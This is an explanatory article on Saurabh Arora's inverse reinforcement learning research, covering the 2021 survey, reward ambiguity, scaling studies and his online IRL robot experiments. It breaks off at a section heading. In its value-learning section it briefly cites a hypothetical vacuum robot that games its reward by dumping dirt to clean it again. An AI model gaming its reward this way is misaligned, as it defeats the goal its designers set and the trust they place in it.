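# Saurabh Arora on inverse reinforcement learning as a route to learning human preferences

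## Who Saurabh Arora is and what inverse reinforcement learning does

Saurabh Arora is a computer scientist who works on inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), a branch of machine learning that infers what an agent wants from what it does. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward, a score for good and bad outcomes, and searches for behaviour that earns a high score. IRL instead takes recorded behaviour, such as a driver's or a helicopter pilot's, and looks for the reward that would explain it. With Prashant Doshi, a professor at the University of Georgia, Arora wrote *A survey of inverse reinforcement learning* (2021), which reviews the field's methods and open problems.

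The survey has also attracted readers interested less in robots than in AI safety. If a machine can infer a driver's preferences from their driving, perhaps it could infer people's values from how they live, and nobody would have to write those values down. Arora and Doshi do not argue this, so any lesson about human values is an inference from their work. The survey's main text concerns preferences about how to carry out a task, and Arora has made no known public statement on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people actually want.

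### Arora's path to the subject

Arora earned a bachelor's degree at the University of Delhi in 2008 and a master's at the University of Delaware in 2016. The Delaware research was already about teaching machines by example, but it used IRL mainly as a method for comparison. *Programming by demonstration for Locally k-Testable tasks* (Arora and Tanner, 2016) described a task as a formal language, a set of permitted sequences of symbols. In a locally k-testable language, whether a sequence belongs depends on the short runs of neighbouring symbols within it. The Delaware thesis on the same method, *Attributes of programming by demonstration of a task* (2016), reports a test in which an agent had to cross a grid without making forbidden moves. The new method learned every acceptable way of finishing, while IRL struggled to do so without extra demonstrations. However, the new method's computing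 time grew exponentially with the number of symbols.

Arora then moved to Doshi's THINC Lab at Georgia and completed a doctorate in August 2023. The dissertation, *Framework and Algorithms for Online Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Imperfect Observations*, is about learning rewards from data that arrive a little at a time, with parts missing, mixed together or wrong. Its committee included Scott Niekum, who co-wrote IRL papers that the survey cites, and Bikramjit Banerjee, who wrote several papers with Arora and Doshi on the dissertation's methods.

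Doshi would like robots to learn tasks by watching others perform them, according to the University of Georgia's page *Prashant Doshi*, and the lab tests this mainly on onion sorting. InversAI, a company Doshi co-founded, is testing robots in Georgia's onion sheds. This work helps explain what "preferences" means in Arora's papers. An onion sorter may prefer to inspect each onion closely, which is accurate, or to roll many at once under the hand, which is fast, and a preference of this kind is much narrower than a person's values.

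The survey took more than three years to appear. The journal *Artificial Intelligence* received it on 30 October 2017, and the two authors posted a preprint, *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the following June. The final version came out online on 24 March 2021. They were still revising it in February 2021 and cited work from 2020, so it describes the field around the start of 2021. Researchers still cite it, for instance in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

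### Reading a driver's preferences

Arora and Doshi explain IRL with a car trying to join a congested freeway. Car B is on the entry ramp, and car A is right beside it on the freeway. B's driver has to slow to the speed of the traffic and merge behind A. The problem is to infer what this driver cares about, and how much.

To make that a mathematical question, IRL usually models the driving as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has five ingredients:

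- **States** are the situations the driver can be in, such as B's position and its speed relative to A.
- **Actions** are the available choices, here braking, decelerating, accelerating gently and so on.
- **Transition probabilities** give the chance of each next state, given the present state and the action.
- **The reward function** gives a number to each situation or action, standing for how much the driver wants it.
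- **The discount factor**, written γ and lying between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that come later. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 1 three steps away counts as 0.9³, or about 0.73.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, and not on how the car got there.

A policy is a rule that says which action to take in each state. Its value is the total discounted reward that someone following it can expect, starting from a state s₀:

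V(s₀) = E[R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + …]

Here E is the average over all possible outcomes, and an optimal policy is one with the highest possible value from every state. Reinforcement learning looks for such a policy when the rewards are available, but in IRL they are missing.

Instead, the learner has a demonstration, which is a set of trajectories, each a recorded sequence of states and actions. A public dataset called NGSIM contains such records for freeway merging. The field calls the observed agent the expert, even when it is an ordinary driver, and the agent doing the inferring the learner. The IRL problem is to find the reward function that best explains the expert's behaviour, given the demonstration and the MDP without its reward function. In the classical version, the learner knows the transition probabilities, sees every state and action correctly, and assumes that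 the expert follows an optimal policy. Much of Arora's later work drops one or another of these strong assumptions.

The learner also needs some idea of what a reward function might look like, since the space of all possible ones is enormous. A common choice is a weighted sum of features:

R(s, a) = w₁φ₁(s, a) + w₂φ₂(s, a) + … + wₖφₖ(s, a)

Each φ is a feature, a measurable aspect of the situation such as the gap to car A, the gap to the car behind, or the difference in speed. Each w is a feature weight, which sets how much that aspect counts. The learner then has to find only k numbers instead of a whole function.

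This is a large simplification, and it puts a lot of responsibility on whoever chooses the features. Suppose the driver also avoids merging in front of trucks, but no feature represents trucks. Then no weight can represent that preference directly. The learner has to fit the driver's caution using the features it has, perhaps by inferring that the driver wants a very large gap to every car.

### Why bother with a reward?

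Arora and Doshi give two main reasons for learning the reward, even though copying the driver's actions and ignoring motives would be simpler.

One benefit of IRL is that it spares the designer from writing a reward by hand. For the merging car, a designer might award +1 for any action near the junction that brings B's speed closer to A's, and −1 for any action that widens the difference. This captures the need to slow down, but leaves out keeping a safe distance behind A and not cutting in too close to the car behind. The designer has to add terms for these and then decide how they trade off against each other, often by trial and error. Rough rewards are good enough for many tasks, as Arora and Doshi acknowledge, but some tasks require a delicate balance. In their best-known example, the reward for flying a helicopter had 24 features, which would be very hard to weight by hand. Researchers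 used IRL to learn an expert operator's preferences over these features from recorded flights, then used the learned reward to train a remote-controlled helicopter to perform advanced manoeuvres.

The other reason is that a reward should transfer to new conditions better than a policy does. If the ramp ices over, braking has less predictable effects, so a rule about when to brake that worked on dry tarmac may cause a crash. The driver still wants to get onto the freeway promptly and without hitting anyone. A learner that knows this can work out a new policy for ice, but one that has only copied the old policy cannot. Similarly, when the learner meets states that were absent from the demonstration, it may only need to extend the reward to cover them.

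The transfer argument is convincing for the driver's true reward. It is weaker for the reward a learner infers, which may produce exactly the driver's behavior on the dry ramp but different behavior on the ice.

### From animal behaviour to human values

The idea goes back to Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, who set out the problem in a three-page paper, *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)* (1998), at a conference on computational learning theory. Two years later, Andrew Ng and Russell published *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, which derived three algorithms for the problem and characterised the set of all reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. Researchers have been dealing ever since with the fact that more than one reward function can explain the same policy. Ng and Russell wanted to use inverse reinforcement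 learning to acquire skills from an expert and to discover what reward a "natural system" is optimising.

Value learning is the proposal that an AI system should learn what people value instead of pursuing an objective its designers fixed in advance. Its proponents worry that fixed objectives go wrong in ways the designers did not foresee. In a standard example, a designer rewards a vacuum robot each time it cleans up dirt, so the robot earns the most reward by repeatedly dumping the dirt back on the floor and cleaning it up again.

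Russell was originally interested partly in computational models of human and animal behaviour, which are difficult to specify by hand. When he and others later turned to the danger of machines with badly chosen objectives, IRL already offered a way to infer an objective from observed behaviour, so they used it as a starting point for learning human values.

This move makes the transfer argument much more important. An onion-sorting robot will mostly face situations like those it was shown, but a system meant to act on human values will have to make choices that no human has demonstrated. For those choices, the reward has to be right in ways the demonstrations may never have tested.

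### One commuter, two explanations

A small made-up example shows how this can fail even when the learner does everything correctly. A commuter chooses each morning between two routes. Route A takes 20 minutes and has a $3 toll. Route B takes 30 minutes and is free. The learner assumes that the commuter dislikes minutes and tolls and nothing else, so the reward for a route is

R = −(wₜ × minutes + wₘ × toll)

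where wₜ is the weight on a minute and wₘ the weight on a dollar. The task is to find the two weights.

Over ten mornings the commuter takes route A eight times and route B twice. Strictly optimal behaviour does not easily explain this, because someone who always took the better route would vary only if the two were exactly tied. A looser assumption is that the probability of a choice is proportional to exp(reward), which makes better options more likely but still allows worse ones. Arora and Doshi apply the same rule to whole trajectories in their account of maximum entropy IRL, a method that matches the expert's average features while assuming as little else as possible about the behaviour.

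Under this rule only the difference in reward between the routes matters. A's reward exceeds B's by 10wₜ − 3wₘ, since A saves ten minutes and costs three dollars. The commuter favours A by four to one, so the best-fitting weights satisfy

10wₜ − 3wₘ = ln 4 ≈ 1.386

That is one equation with two unknowns. Any pair of weights on this line fits the ten mornings exactly as well as any other. Now suppose that a new route C opens, taking 15 minutes with a $6 toll, and the learner has to predict whether the commuter will prefer it to A. Two of the many pairs that fit give these answers:

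| Weight on a minute (wₜ) | Weight on a dollar (wₘ) | Chance of A over B | Chance of C over A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1386 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 0.3386 | 0.6667 | 0.80 | 0.42 |

With the first pair, the commuter does not care about money and tends to take the faster road. With the second, a minute is worth about 51 cents to the commuter, so Route A is a bargain compared with B because it saves ten minutes at 30 cents each. Route C saves another five minutes over A, but at 60 cents each, which is too much. Both explanations fit every morning in the record, but they lead to different predictions about what the commuter will probably do next.

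Other weights give more extreme answers. If the learner requires only that neither weight be negative, the weights that fit allow any chance of choosing C from 0.67 down to almost zero. This is called reward ambiguity, which means that many different reward functions explain the same behaviour equally well. A policy copied from the ten mornings would give no prediction about C, whereas inferring a reward gives a range of possible predictions. Choosing one of them requires an assumption that the commuter's behaviour did not supply.

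Watching the commuter at the same fork for a thousand mornings would estimate the four-to-one odds more precisely but still give only one equation for two weights. Watching them choose between A and C would give a second equation, enough to determine both weights, because those odds fix a different combination, 5wₜ − 3wₘ. The answer would still depend on the assumptions that minutes and tolls are all the commuter cares about and that the exponential rule correctly describes the mornings when they take the worse road.

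## What the 2021 survey found

Arora and Doshi wrote a qualitative review and reran no experiments, so their comparisons between methods are only as reliable as the studies they read. For instance, they report that maximum entropy IRL handles an imperfect demonstration of helicopter flight better than an older method, but that result comes from the inventors of maximum entropy IRL. The survey is a better guide to what makes IRL difficult, and later work has tested several of its conclusions.

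### Five challenges

Accurate inference is difficult because many reward functions can explain the same behaviour, and a small set of demonstrations makes this ambiguity worse. In the extreme case, a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it fits any behaviour and provides no information about the expert.

Generalisation means extending the reward to states and actions missing from the demonstrations. A learner that generalises well can manage with fewer demonstrations, so designers are tempted to provide fewer, but less data also makes the learned reward more likely to be wrong. Designers can check the learned reward by withholding some trajectories and testing whether the learned policy predicts them.

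IRL also depends on the features and transition probabilities that the designer supplies as prior knowledge. The features have to cover everything the expert cares about and keep those things distinct. The transition probabilities have to include any noise in the expert's movements. If a robot's gripper sometimes slips and the model leaves this out, the learner may mistake the slips for choices.

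The computation required for inverse reinforcement learning grows faster than the size of the problem. Most methods solve a whole Markov decision process for every reward function they try, and the number of states rises exponentially with the number of variables that describe a state. Ten variables with ten possible values each give ten billion states. Larger problems also need more demonstrations to cover them.

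The last challenge is deciding whether to adjust the reward directly or to match the expert's policy and obtain a reward along the way. Arora and Doshi judge that learning the reward directly generalises better, though the resulting policy may not reproduce what the expert did. Policy matching degrades more when the demonstration misses some states.

*A survey of inverse reinforcement learning* (Adams, Cody and Beling, 2022) describes some experimental evidence on a related choice, whether to infer a reward at all. Piot, Geist and Pietquin compared IRL with methods that only copy the policy. When the reward was complicated and the environment stayed the same, estimating the reward tended to add error. IRL clearly did better when the reward was simple or the dynamics changed, which gives some support to the idea that rewards transfer better than policies.

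### Measuring success

Checking a learned reward by comparing it with the true one, number by number, can mislead in both directions. Doubling every reward and adding five changes all the numbers but does not change the optimal policy. Two reward functions may also agree almost everywhere and still produce very different behaviour, because they differ in a few states that matter.

Researchers therefore compare behaviour instead. Inverse learning error (ILE) is the value lost, by the expert's true reward, when the learned policy replaces the expert's:

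ILE = ‖V(expert's policy) − V(learned policy)‖

The bars stand for a norm, which combines the differences across all states into a single number. Learned behaviour accuracy (LBA) is the share of states in which the learned policy picks the expert's action, and Arora and Doshi count only the states in the demonstration.

If a learned driving policy agrees with the expert in 99 of 100 demonstrated states but accelerates into car A in the remaining one, its LBA is 99%, yet its ILE is large. If the policy instead passes an obstacle on the left where the expert passed on the right, and both ways are equally good, LBA falls while ILE stays at zero.

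ILE has weaknesses too. Computing it requires the true reward, which researchers have in a simulation they wrote but not for a real driver. ILE also tests the learned reward only through the policy that reward produces in one environment. Both explanations of the commuter's choices would get a perfect score of zero at the original fork, even though they disagree about the new route.

### Four ways to choose a reward

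Most IRL methods run the same loop:

1. Guess a reward function.
2. Solve the MDP with that reward to get a policy.
3. Compare the policy's behaviour with the demonstration.
4. Adjust the reward to shrink the difference, then return to step 2.

Arora and Doshi sort the methods into four families by the mathematics each method uses for the comparison and the adjustment. The families also differ in how they handle reward ambiguity.

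Margin methods look for a reward under which the expert's behaviour beats the alternatives by as much as possible. Ng and Russell's early version maximises the gap in value between the expert's action and the next-best one, summed over all states. This steers the learner away from the all-zero reward, under which every gap is zero. Abbeel and Ng's later version reduces the difference between the expert's average features and the learned policy's. The number of demonstrations it needs depends on the number of features, not the number of states. But the expert's true reward may not have the widest margin, and some early margin methods gave zero probability to actions the expert had taken.

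Maximum entropy IRL tries to assume less. It looks for a probability distribution over trajectories, written Pr(τ), that is as spread out as possible while still matching the expert's average features:

maximise −Σ Pr(τ) log Pr(τ)

subject to Σ Pr(τ) = 1 and Σ Pr(τ)φᵢ(τ) = φ̄ᵢ for every feature i

Here φᵢ(τ) is the total of feature i along trajectory τ, and φ̄ᵢ is its average in the demonstration. When actions have predictable effects, the solution has the form

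Pr(τ) = exp(w₁φ₁(τ) + … + wₖφₖ(τ)) / Z(w)

where Z(w) makes the probabilities add up to one. The weights w are the feature weights of the reward, so trajectories with more reward are exponentially more likely. To find the weights, the learner compares its own average features with the expert's. If the expert keeps larger gaps between cars than the model predicts, the weight on gaps goes up, and the process repeats until the averages match.

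Only one distribution has the most entropy, so the method yields a single distribution over behaviour, but more than one reward may fit it. In the commuter example, which uses the same exponential rule, many pairs of weights produce exactly the same distribution.

Bayesian methods keep many candidate rewards and give each a probability. They begin with a prior, which is the probability of each reward R before seeing any behaviour, and update it with the demonstration D:

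Pr(R | D) ∝ Pr(D | R) × Pr(R)

To calculate Pr(D | R), the learner needs to know how likely the expert is to take each action if R is the true reward. A common choice makes the probability of action a in state s proportional to exp(β × Q(s, a)), where Q is the value of taking that action and behaving optimally afterwards. A higher β means that the expert chooses more reliably. If one of two actions is better by 1, the expert picks it 73% of the time when β is 1 and over 99% of the time when β is 5. (Arora and Doshi print the formula with Q divided by β, which contradicts their own comment that a lower β means more randomness.)

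This approach represents ambiguity most explicitly, because the final probabilities show how much uncertainty remains. A learner can use them to request more demonstrations from the expert in the states where it is least certain. However, when two rewards predict the same behaviour, data cannot change their relative probabilities, so any preference between them comes from the choice of prior.

The fourth family uses classification and regression, the standard tools for learning from labelled examples. One method, SCIRL, treats each state as an input and the expert's action as its correct label, then trains a classifier whose scores depend on the feature weights. A margin inside the classifier resolves ambiguity. SCIRL avoids solving the MDP repeatedly, but it assumes that the expert's action was the best one. Another method, FIRL, uses regression to grow a tree that builds its own features.

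Arora and Doshi call the field's collective progress on ambiguity a key milestone. *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2024) instead names ambiguity as the factor that most limits real-world use of IRL. Lazzati and colleagues have the better case, because a method can settle on one reward only by adding an assumption that the demonstration may not test.

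### Dropping the classical assumptions

The survey also covers four extensions of basic IRL, each of which makes the problem more realistic.

When observation is imperfect, the learner sees only part of the expert's behaviour, or sees it through noisy sensors. In one example, a robot had to get past two patrolling robots after watching only part of their route. It inferred their rewards, predicted where they would go and planned a path around them. When there are multiple tasks, the demonstration mixes trajectories that reflect different rewards, and the learner must work out which trajectories share a reward, sometimes without knowing how many rewards there are. Arora's later algorithms deal with both problems.

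Incomplete models lack some of the transition probabilities or features. Bogert and Doshi handled missing probabilities by breaking movements into parts. The chance that a robot moves straight ahead, for example, depends on whether its two wheels turn at the same speed, and the learner can estimate this from other movements it has seen. Nonlinear rewards replace the weighted sum with a more flexible function, such as a neural network. A network can work without hand-picked features, but it has many more parameters and needs more data to set them.

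Adams and colleagues reached a similar view of the field a year later. They say that the basic algorithms are very well developed, but that extensions, especially methods that do not require a model of the environment, need work before IRL can be widely useful. Their survey sorts methods into three main families, with a miscellaneous group in place of classification and regression. It is more helpful on applications, which it groups by whether the aim is to imitate, interact with or understand the expert. It also covers cooperative IRL, in which a person and a robot work together to maximise the person's reward, which only the person knows.

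### From dozens of states to the world's roads

The survey's harshest criticism of IRL, that it cannot handle problems larger than "a few dozens of states" and about ten actions, was too strong even in 2021. Arora and Doshi report elsewhere in the survey that maximum entropy IRL had handled thousands of states and actions with the help of approximations.

Barnes and colleagues (2023), in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, worked at a much larger scale. Their MDP had about 200 million states, each a road segment, and they trained on 110 million routes that people had taken while using navigation. They aimed to recommend the routes that travellers prefer, and counted a recommendation as correct only if it matched the traveller's route exactly.

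The baseline was predicted travel time plus hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads. IRL raised accuracy, in relative terms, by 15.9% for driving and 24.1% for two-wheelers such as mopeds. For driving worldwide, the share of exact matches rose from about 43% to about 50%.

Arora and Doshi had suggested speeding up IRL with general-purpose search techniques such as cuckoo search and the firefly algorithm. The Google team instead used the structure of roads, dividing the world into regions, learning a separate reward for each and compressing the road graph. They also invented an algorithm that considers many possible paths for the next few turns, then assumes the traveller takes the best path from there. It trained 70% faster than maximum entropy IRL when it looked ten steps ahead. Training the final model still took the equivalent of 1.4 years on a single graphics processor,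 with the work spread over many machines.

So the complaint about scale no longer holds for route finding. But roads are an unusually convenient case, because the map is available in advance and a left turn always leads to the same street. Barnes and colleagues expect their techniques to work on other MDPs, but they tested them only on routes.

Their study also compares three of the four families on the same problem, which a literature review cannot do. The table gives the percentage of driving routes matched exactly in nine test cities. The hand-tuned system scored 42.7%.

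| Method | Weighted features | A reward for each road segment | Neural network plus segment rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | 42.4 | 48.5 | 46.8 |
| Bayesian | 45.2 | 49.0 | 49.9 |
| Maximum entropy | 45.2 | 49.2 | 50.1 |
| The Google team's algorithm | 45.5 | 49.3 | 50.3 |

The margin method trails, but the other three methods are within half a point of each other in every column. The form of the reward matters more, since giving each road segment its own reward adds roughly four to six points whichever algorithm is used.

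Some of that gain has little to do with preferences. In Nottingham, the map wrongly marked a road as private because of a gate that is never closed. People drove through, so the model learned a large positive reward for that stretch. The reward cancels out the map's mistake and presumably does not reflect any special liking for the road. Barnes and colleagues acknowledge that their model will learn some rewards that do not reflect what travellers want. Checking how well the model's routes match real ones cannot identify those rewards, for the same reason that a high LBA cannot.

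### How much data IRL needs

In 2021 Arora and Doshi complained that very few researchers had proved how much data their methods need. The field has made the most progress on this problem since then.

Much of the new theory accepts that behaviour cannot single out one reward and asks for the feasible reward set, which contains every reward that makes the expert's policy optimal. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use an exact description of this set. Leaving out the time step, every reward in it has the form

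r(s, a) = V(s) − E[V(next state)] − penalty(s, a)

The penalty is zero for actions the expert takes and can be zero or any positive number for the rest. V can be any function of the state, as long as the rewards stay within their allowed range. Setting the penalty and V to zero gives the all-zero reward.

They then proved that any method for estimating this set needs a number of samples of at least the order of

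(H³SA / ε²) × (S + log(1/δ))

where S is the number of states, A the number of actions, H the number of steps in the task, ε the acceptable error and δ the acceptable chance of failure. They also gave a simple algorithm that nearly achieves this minimum. When there are many states, doubling their number roughly quadruples the data required, and this is in a convenient setting where the learner can ask what the expert would do in any state.

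Researchers often use prior knowledge to narrow the set of possible rewards, for example by requiring that the reward depend only on the state, not the action. In the same paper, Metelli and colleagues built a case in which two models of the environment are almost identical, but the sets of rewards that meet this requirement are far apart. A tiny error in the transition probabilities can therefore lead to a very different reward.

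Lazzati and colleagues proved that estimating the whole set of rewards is impractical for large problems, even when rewards and transitions are both weighted sums of known features, because the number of expert samples needed still grows with the number of states. They proposed instead scoring each reward by the value the expert appears to lose under it by not behaving optimally. Their algorithm can estimate this score with an amount of exploration that depends on the number of features and not on the number of states. In *Reward Compatibility*, Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025) extended the approach to experts who make mistakes and, for small problems, to learners that cannot explore.

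None of this removes the ambiguity, and the all-zero reward still gets a perfect score. Metelli (2024) writes in *Recent Advancements in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that IRL "still grapples with limited understanding" compared with ordinary reinforcement learning. Work on the feasible set continues, for example in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026).

Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2025), in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied what happens when the learner plans less far ahead than the expert did. A short horizon leaves fewer possible policies, so the learner is less likely to overfit a small demonstration. But if the horizon is too short, the learner ignores consequences that the expert cared about. They proved an upper limit on the learner's loss, measured much like ILE, that favours an intermediate horizon, and their experiments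 on four tasks supported this. The result bears directly on the problem of generalising from little data described in the survey.

### Shared tests and newer reviews

Both surveys include the complaint that IRL has no standard set of test problems. Arora and Doshi contrast it with ordinary reinforcement learning, where everyone could use the same environments from OpenAI's Gym library. Adams and colleagues call the lack of such tests a bottleneck.

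This complaint still largely holds, although researchers now have more tools in common. *Recursive Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites imitation, a shared code library of IRL and imitation algorithms, and *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites Gymnasium, a standard interface for reinforcement learning environments. These tools make experiments easier to repeat, but neither is a test suite designed for the problems specific to IRL, such as whether a learned reward still works after the environment changes. The Google Maps data cannot serve as one because privacy rules prevent its release.

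Newer reviews cover neighbouring areas. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) covers methods that infer the constraints an expert obeys. For example, a driver who never crosses a solid line may be following such a constraint, which a reward weight on lane position would represent badly. Another review, cited in *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm* (2025), connects IRL with post-training, the stage at which developers shape a language model's behaviour after it has learned to predict text.

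## Arora's algorithms and robot experiments

In the dissertation, Arora develops four algorithms for missing, mixed and faulty observations, all meant for a robot that has to learn while it is still watching.

### Learning in sessions

Most IRL methods are batch methods, which process the whole demonstration once it has been collected. A robot watching an endless patrol never has a whole demonstration, and repeating the full calculation for each new trajectory gets slower as the record grows. *A Framework and Method for Online Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora, Doshi and Banerjee, 2018) presents incremental IRL, or I2RL, a framework that divides the learning into sessions. Each session starts from the MDP without its reward function, the new trajectories, the previous reward estimate and a short summary of the earlier data. It produces a revised reward estimate and a new summary, after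 which the learner can discard the trajectories.

For methods that match average features, the summary can be just the number of earlier trajectories and their average for each feature. If 20 earlier trajectories average 0.60 on some feature and five new ones average 0.80, the combined average is (20 × 0.60 + 5 × 0.80) / 25 = 0.64, the same as the full record would give.

Sessions can continue indefinitely or stop when the latest reward explains the data barely better than the previous one. A temporary pause in improvement could trigger this rule too early, so Arora suggests checking how much the score has varied over several recent iterations. Another rule is to stop when inverse learning error (ILE) levels off, but this requires the expert's true policy, so it is useful mainly for testing.

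### Filling in hidden steps

The first new algorithm built on this framework, LME-I2RL, deals with occlusion. A robot in a doorway may see a patroller cross one stretch of corridor and nothing else. If the patroller always turns round out of sight, averaging only the visible steps would suggest that it never turns. LME-I2RL instead alternates between two steps:

1. Using the current feature weights, sample plausible versions of the hidden steps that fit the visible ones, and average the features over the completed trajectories.
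2. Adjust the weights until the maximum entropy model produces the same averages.

The procedure is circular because its guesses about hidden steps depend on the weights they help to estimate, and it can settle on a poor but self-consistent answer. Suresh and Doshi (2022), in *Marginal MAP Estimation for Inverse RL Under Occlusion with Observer Noise*, describe this approach as slow and prone to such local optima. Their alternative is a Bayesian method that sums over the possible hidden steps, and it did better on a toy problem and on a robot sorting produce.

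Working in sessions adds a smaller problem, because once the learner has discarded a trajectory, it cannot fill in the hidden steps again with better weights. Its early guesses stay in the average, although their share shrinks as more data arrive.

### How much the guarantee promises

LME-I2RL comes with a proof about how much data it needs, which is rare in online IRL. The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, a limit on how far the average of independent samples is likely to stray from the true mean. For K features, an allowed error ε in each average (scaled to lie between 0 and 1) and a chance δ of exceeding it, the number of trajectories is

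n = ln(2K/δ) / (2ε²)

One of the patrol tests has six features. With ε and δ both at 0.1, it requires ln(120) / 0.02, or about 239, trajectories. The text beside Arora's table puts ε at 0.05, which would require 957. Sampling the hidden steps adds an error of 0.05 and another 0.1 chance of failure, so the overall confidence is 80%.

The theorem then limits the gap in log-likelihood between the expert's true weights and the learned ones. With a discount factor of 0.99, and 0.075 as the mean of the two errors, the limit is

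4K × 0.075 / (1 − 0.99) = 180

This guarantee is extremely loose. The log-likelihood is an average per trajectory, so with a gap of 180 the true weights could make a typical trajectory about 10⁷⁸ times as probable as the learned weights do. In the experiments a trajectory had five steps, each with one of 124 states and one of four actions, so there were at most 496⁵ possible trajectories. A learner that had learned nothing and treated them all as equally likely would still satisfy the guarantee, because it would fall only ln(496⁵), or about 31, below a perfect score.

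Much of the limit's looseness comes from dividing by 1 − 0.99, which allows for infinitely long trajectories. Over five steps, a discounted feature can total at most 4.9 instead of 100, and using 4.9 would lower the limit to about 9. Even then, the true weights could make a trajectory several thousand times more probable.

Under a further theorem, average regret, the mean shortfall in log-likelihood over all sessions, falls towards zero if the allowed error shrinks in proportion to 1/i, where i is the session number. But halving the error takes four times as much data, so with one trajectory per session, as in the experiments, the data grow too slowly and the guaranteed confidence drops to zero. The theorem also requires the weights to meet the tightening error limit in every session, and Arora acknowledges that the search may get stuck before meeting that limit.

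A useful proof would cover every patrol that met its assumptions, which no experiment can do. But the proof would still be about predicting behaviour, so even a perfect prediction score would not resolve reward ambiguity.

### Getting past a patrol

The main test of LME-I2RL was the patrol problem from the survey, set up with small wheeled robots called TurtleBots in a university building. The learner watched two patrollers from a fixed position and then tried to reach a goal without being seen. It could see less than 30% of the patrol route on one map and 18% on a larger one. A run timed out if learning exceeded a limit based on the time needed to watch, learn and let the patrollers complete two rounds.

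Arora ran 50 physical trials for each data point. With the incremental method, LME-I2RL, the robot's success rate reached nearly 40% on the first map and 35% on the larger one, where the batch method's rate was about ten points lower. On the larger map, LME-I2RL timed out in fewer than 10% of runs, compared with more than 40% for the batch method. The two methods learned comparably accurate policies, so most of the benefit came from finishing sooner. In simulation, LME-I2RL learned up to four times as fast as the batch method and succeeded in about 65% of runs when the learner robot could see the whole route, while the batch method never exceeded 40%.

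With 50 trials each, the difference between 25% and 35% has a standard error of about nine percentage points and could easily be chance. The gap in timeouts is too large to be chance. The robot also reached its 35% after about 22 trajectories, far fewer than the 125 or so at which the theorem starts to give any confidence, so the theorem doesn't explain how well the method worked in the hallway.

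Arora also gave the learner a lot of prior information, including how the patrollers moved and which features to use. On the first map, five of the six features recorded turning round in particular regions. One suitable set of true weights was 0.57 for moving, 0.43 for turning in one region and zero for everything else, so the robot mainly had to work out where the patrollers turned.

A physical trial tests the cameras, the learning and the route planning together, under conditions that a simulator may leave out. However, to get past the patrol, the robot only needs a good enough forecast of where the patrollers will be, and it can make one even if it has learned the wrong reward.

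### Two preferences in one demonstration

When the researchers visited a farm's onion-processing line, they found workers switching between inspecting each onion carefully (pick-inspect-place) and rolling the onions, which was faster but less accurate (roll-pick-place). Ordinary IRL would fit a single reward to both techniques and so would not describe either one properly.

Arora and colleagues first described a method for separating them in a preprint, *Maximum Entropy Multi-Task Inverse RL* (2020), and the published version followed from Arora, Doshi and Banerjee, in *Min-Max Entropy Inverse RL of Multiple Tasks* (2021). The method, MME-MTIRL, sorts trajectories into clusters and learns a reward for each one. Writing H for entropy, it tries to

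maximise H(P₁) + H(P₂) + … − H(π)

while matching the average features of each cluster. P₁ is the distribution over trajectories in the first cluster, and π gives the share of trajectories in each cluster. High entropy within a cluster plays the same part as in ordinary maximum entropy IRL. Low entropy across clusters favours having few of them: H(π) is 0 for a single cluster, 0.69 for two of equal size and 1.39 for four. The learner does not need to know in advance how many preferences there are.

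Maximum entropy also avoids label bias. Earlier multi-task methods calculate a probability for each action separately and multiply these along the trajectory, so a route with many forks can look improbable even when it is good.

Suppose a road splits in two. The left branch leads straight to the goal and has a total reward of 0. The right branch later splits into two routes, each with a total reward of 0.5. If the choice at each fork is made in proportion to exponentiated value, the right branch has a probability of 62%, or 31% for each of its routes, and the left route has 38% despite its lower reward. Maximum entropy assigns probabilities to whole routes instead, giving the two better routes 38% each and the left route 23%.

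Arora measured the correlation between a trajectory's log-likelihood and its reward, using 75 trajectories in a grid world. Under a Bayesian method, the correlation was 0.18, which was not statistically significant. Under maximum entropy it was 1, as it must be when the log-likelihood is a linear function of the reward.

On simulated onion data with known true rewards, MME-MTIRL found the correct two clusters in most runs. DPM-BIRL, a competing Bayesian method, usually found three. Another competing method, EM-MLIRL, requires the number of clusters as an input. When Arora added a third, meaningless behaviour in which the sorter kept considering onions without inspecting them, MME-MTIRL found three clusters in two-thirds of the data sets and four in the rest.

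For the physical test, the methods learned policies from videos of people sorting onions, and a Sawyer robot arm then carried out those policies. The arm sorted 24 onions under each policy, half of them blemished. Precision is the share of binned onions that were blemished, and recall is the share of blemished onions that were binned.

| | Pick-inspect-place: precision, recall | Roll-pick-place: precision, recall |
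|---|---|---|
| Expert | 100%, 58% | 69%, 75% |
| MME-MTIRL | 87.5%, 58% | 69%, 75% |
| DPM-BIRL | 70%, 58% | 69%, 75% |
| EM-MLIRL | 67%, 50% | 60%, 50% |
| MME-MTIRL in sessions | 100%, 67% | 71%, 83% |

The differences are smaller than they look. The expert binned seven blemished onions and no good ones, while MME-MTIRL binned seven blemished onions and one good one, which accounts for the drop from 100% to 87.5%. DPM-BIRL binned three good onions but matched MME-MTIRL exactly at roll-pick-place. The trial shows that a robot can learn both techniques from mixed videos and carry them out, but 24 onions are too few to rank the methods. The simulated results, averaged over ten runs per data point, are better evidence for the ranking.

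The version that learns in sessions had higher recall than the expert. Onions disappeared from the table after a fixed time, so a robot that finished learning sooner had longer to sort them. Recall therefore reflects both how quickly and how well the robot learned the task.

### Mistaking a sensor error for a choice

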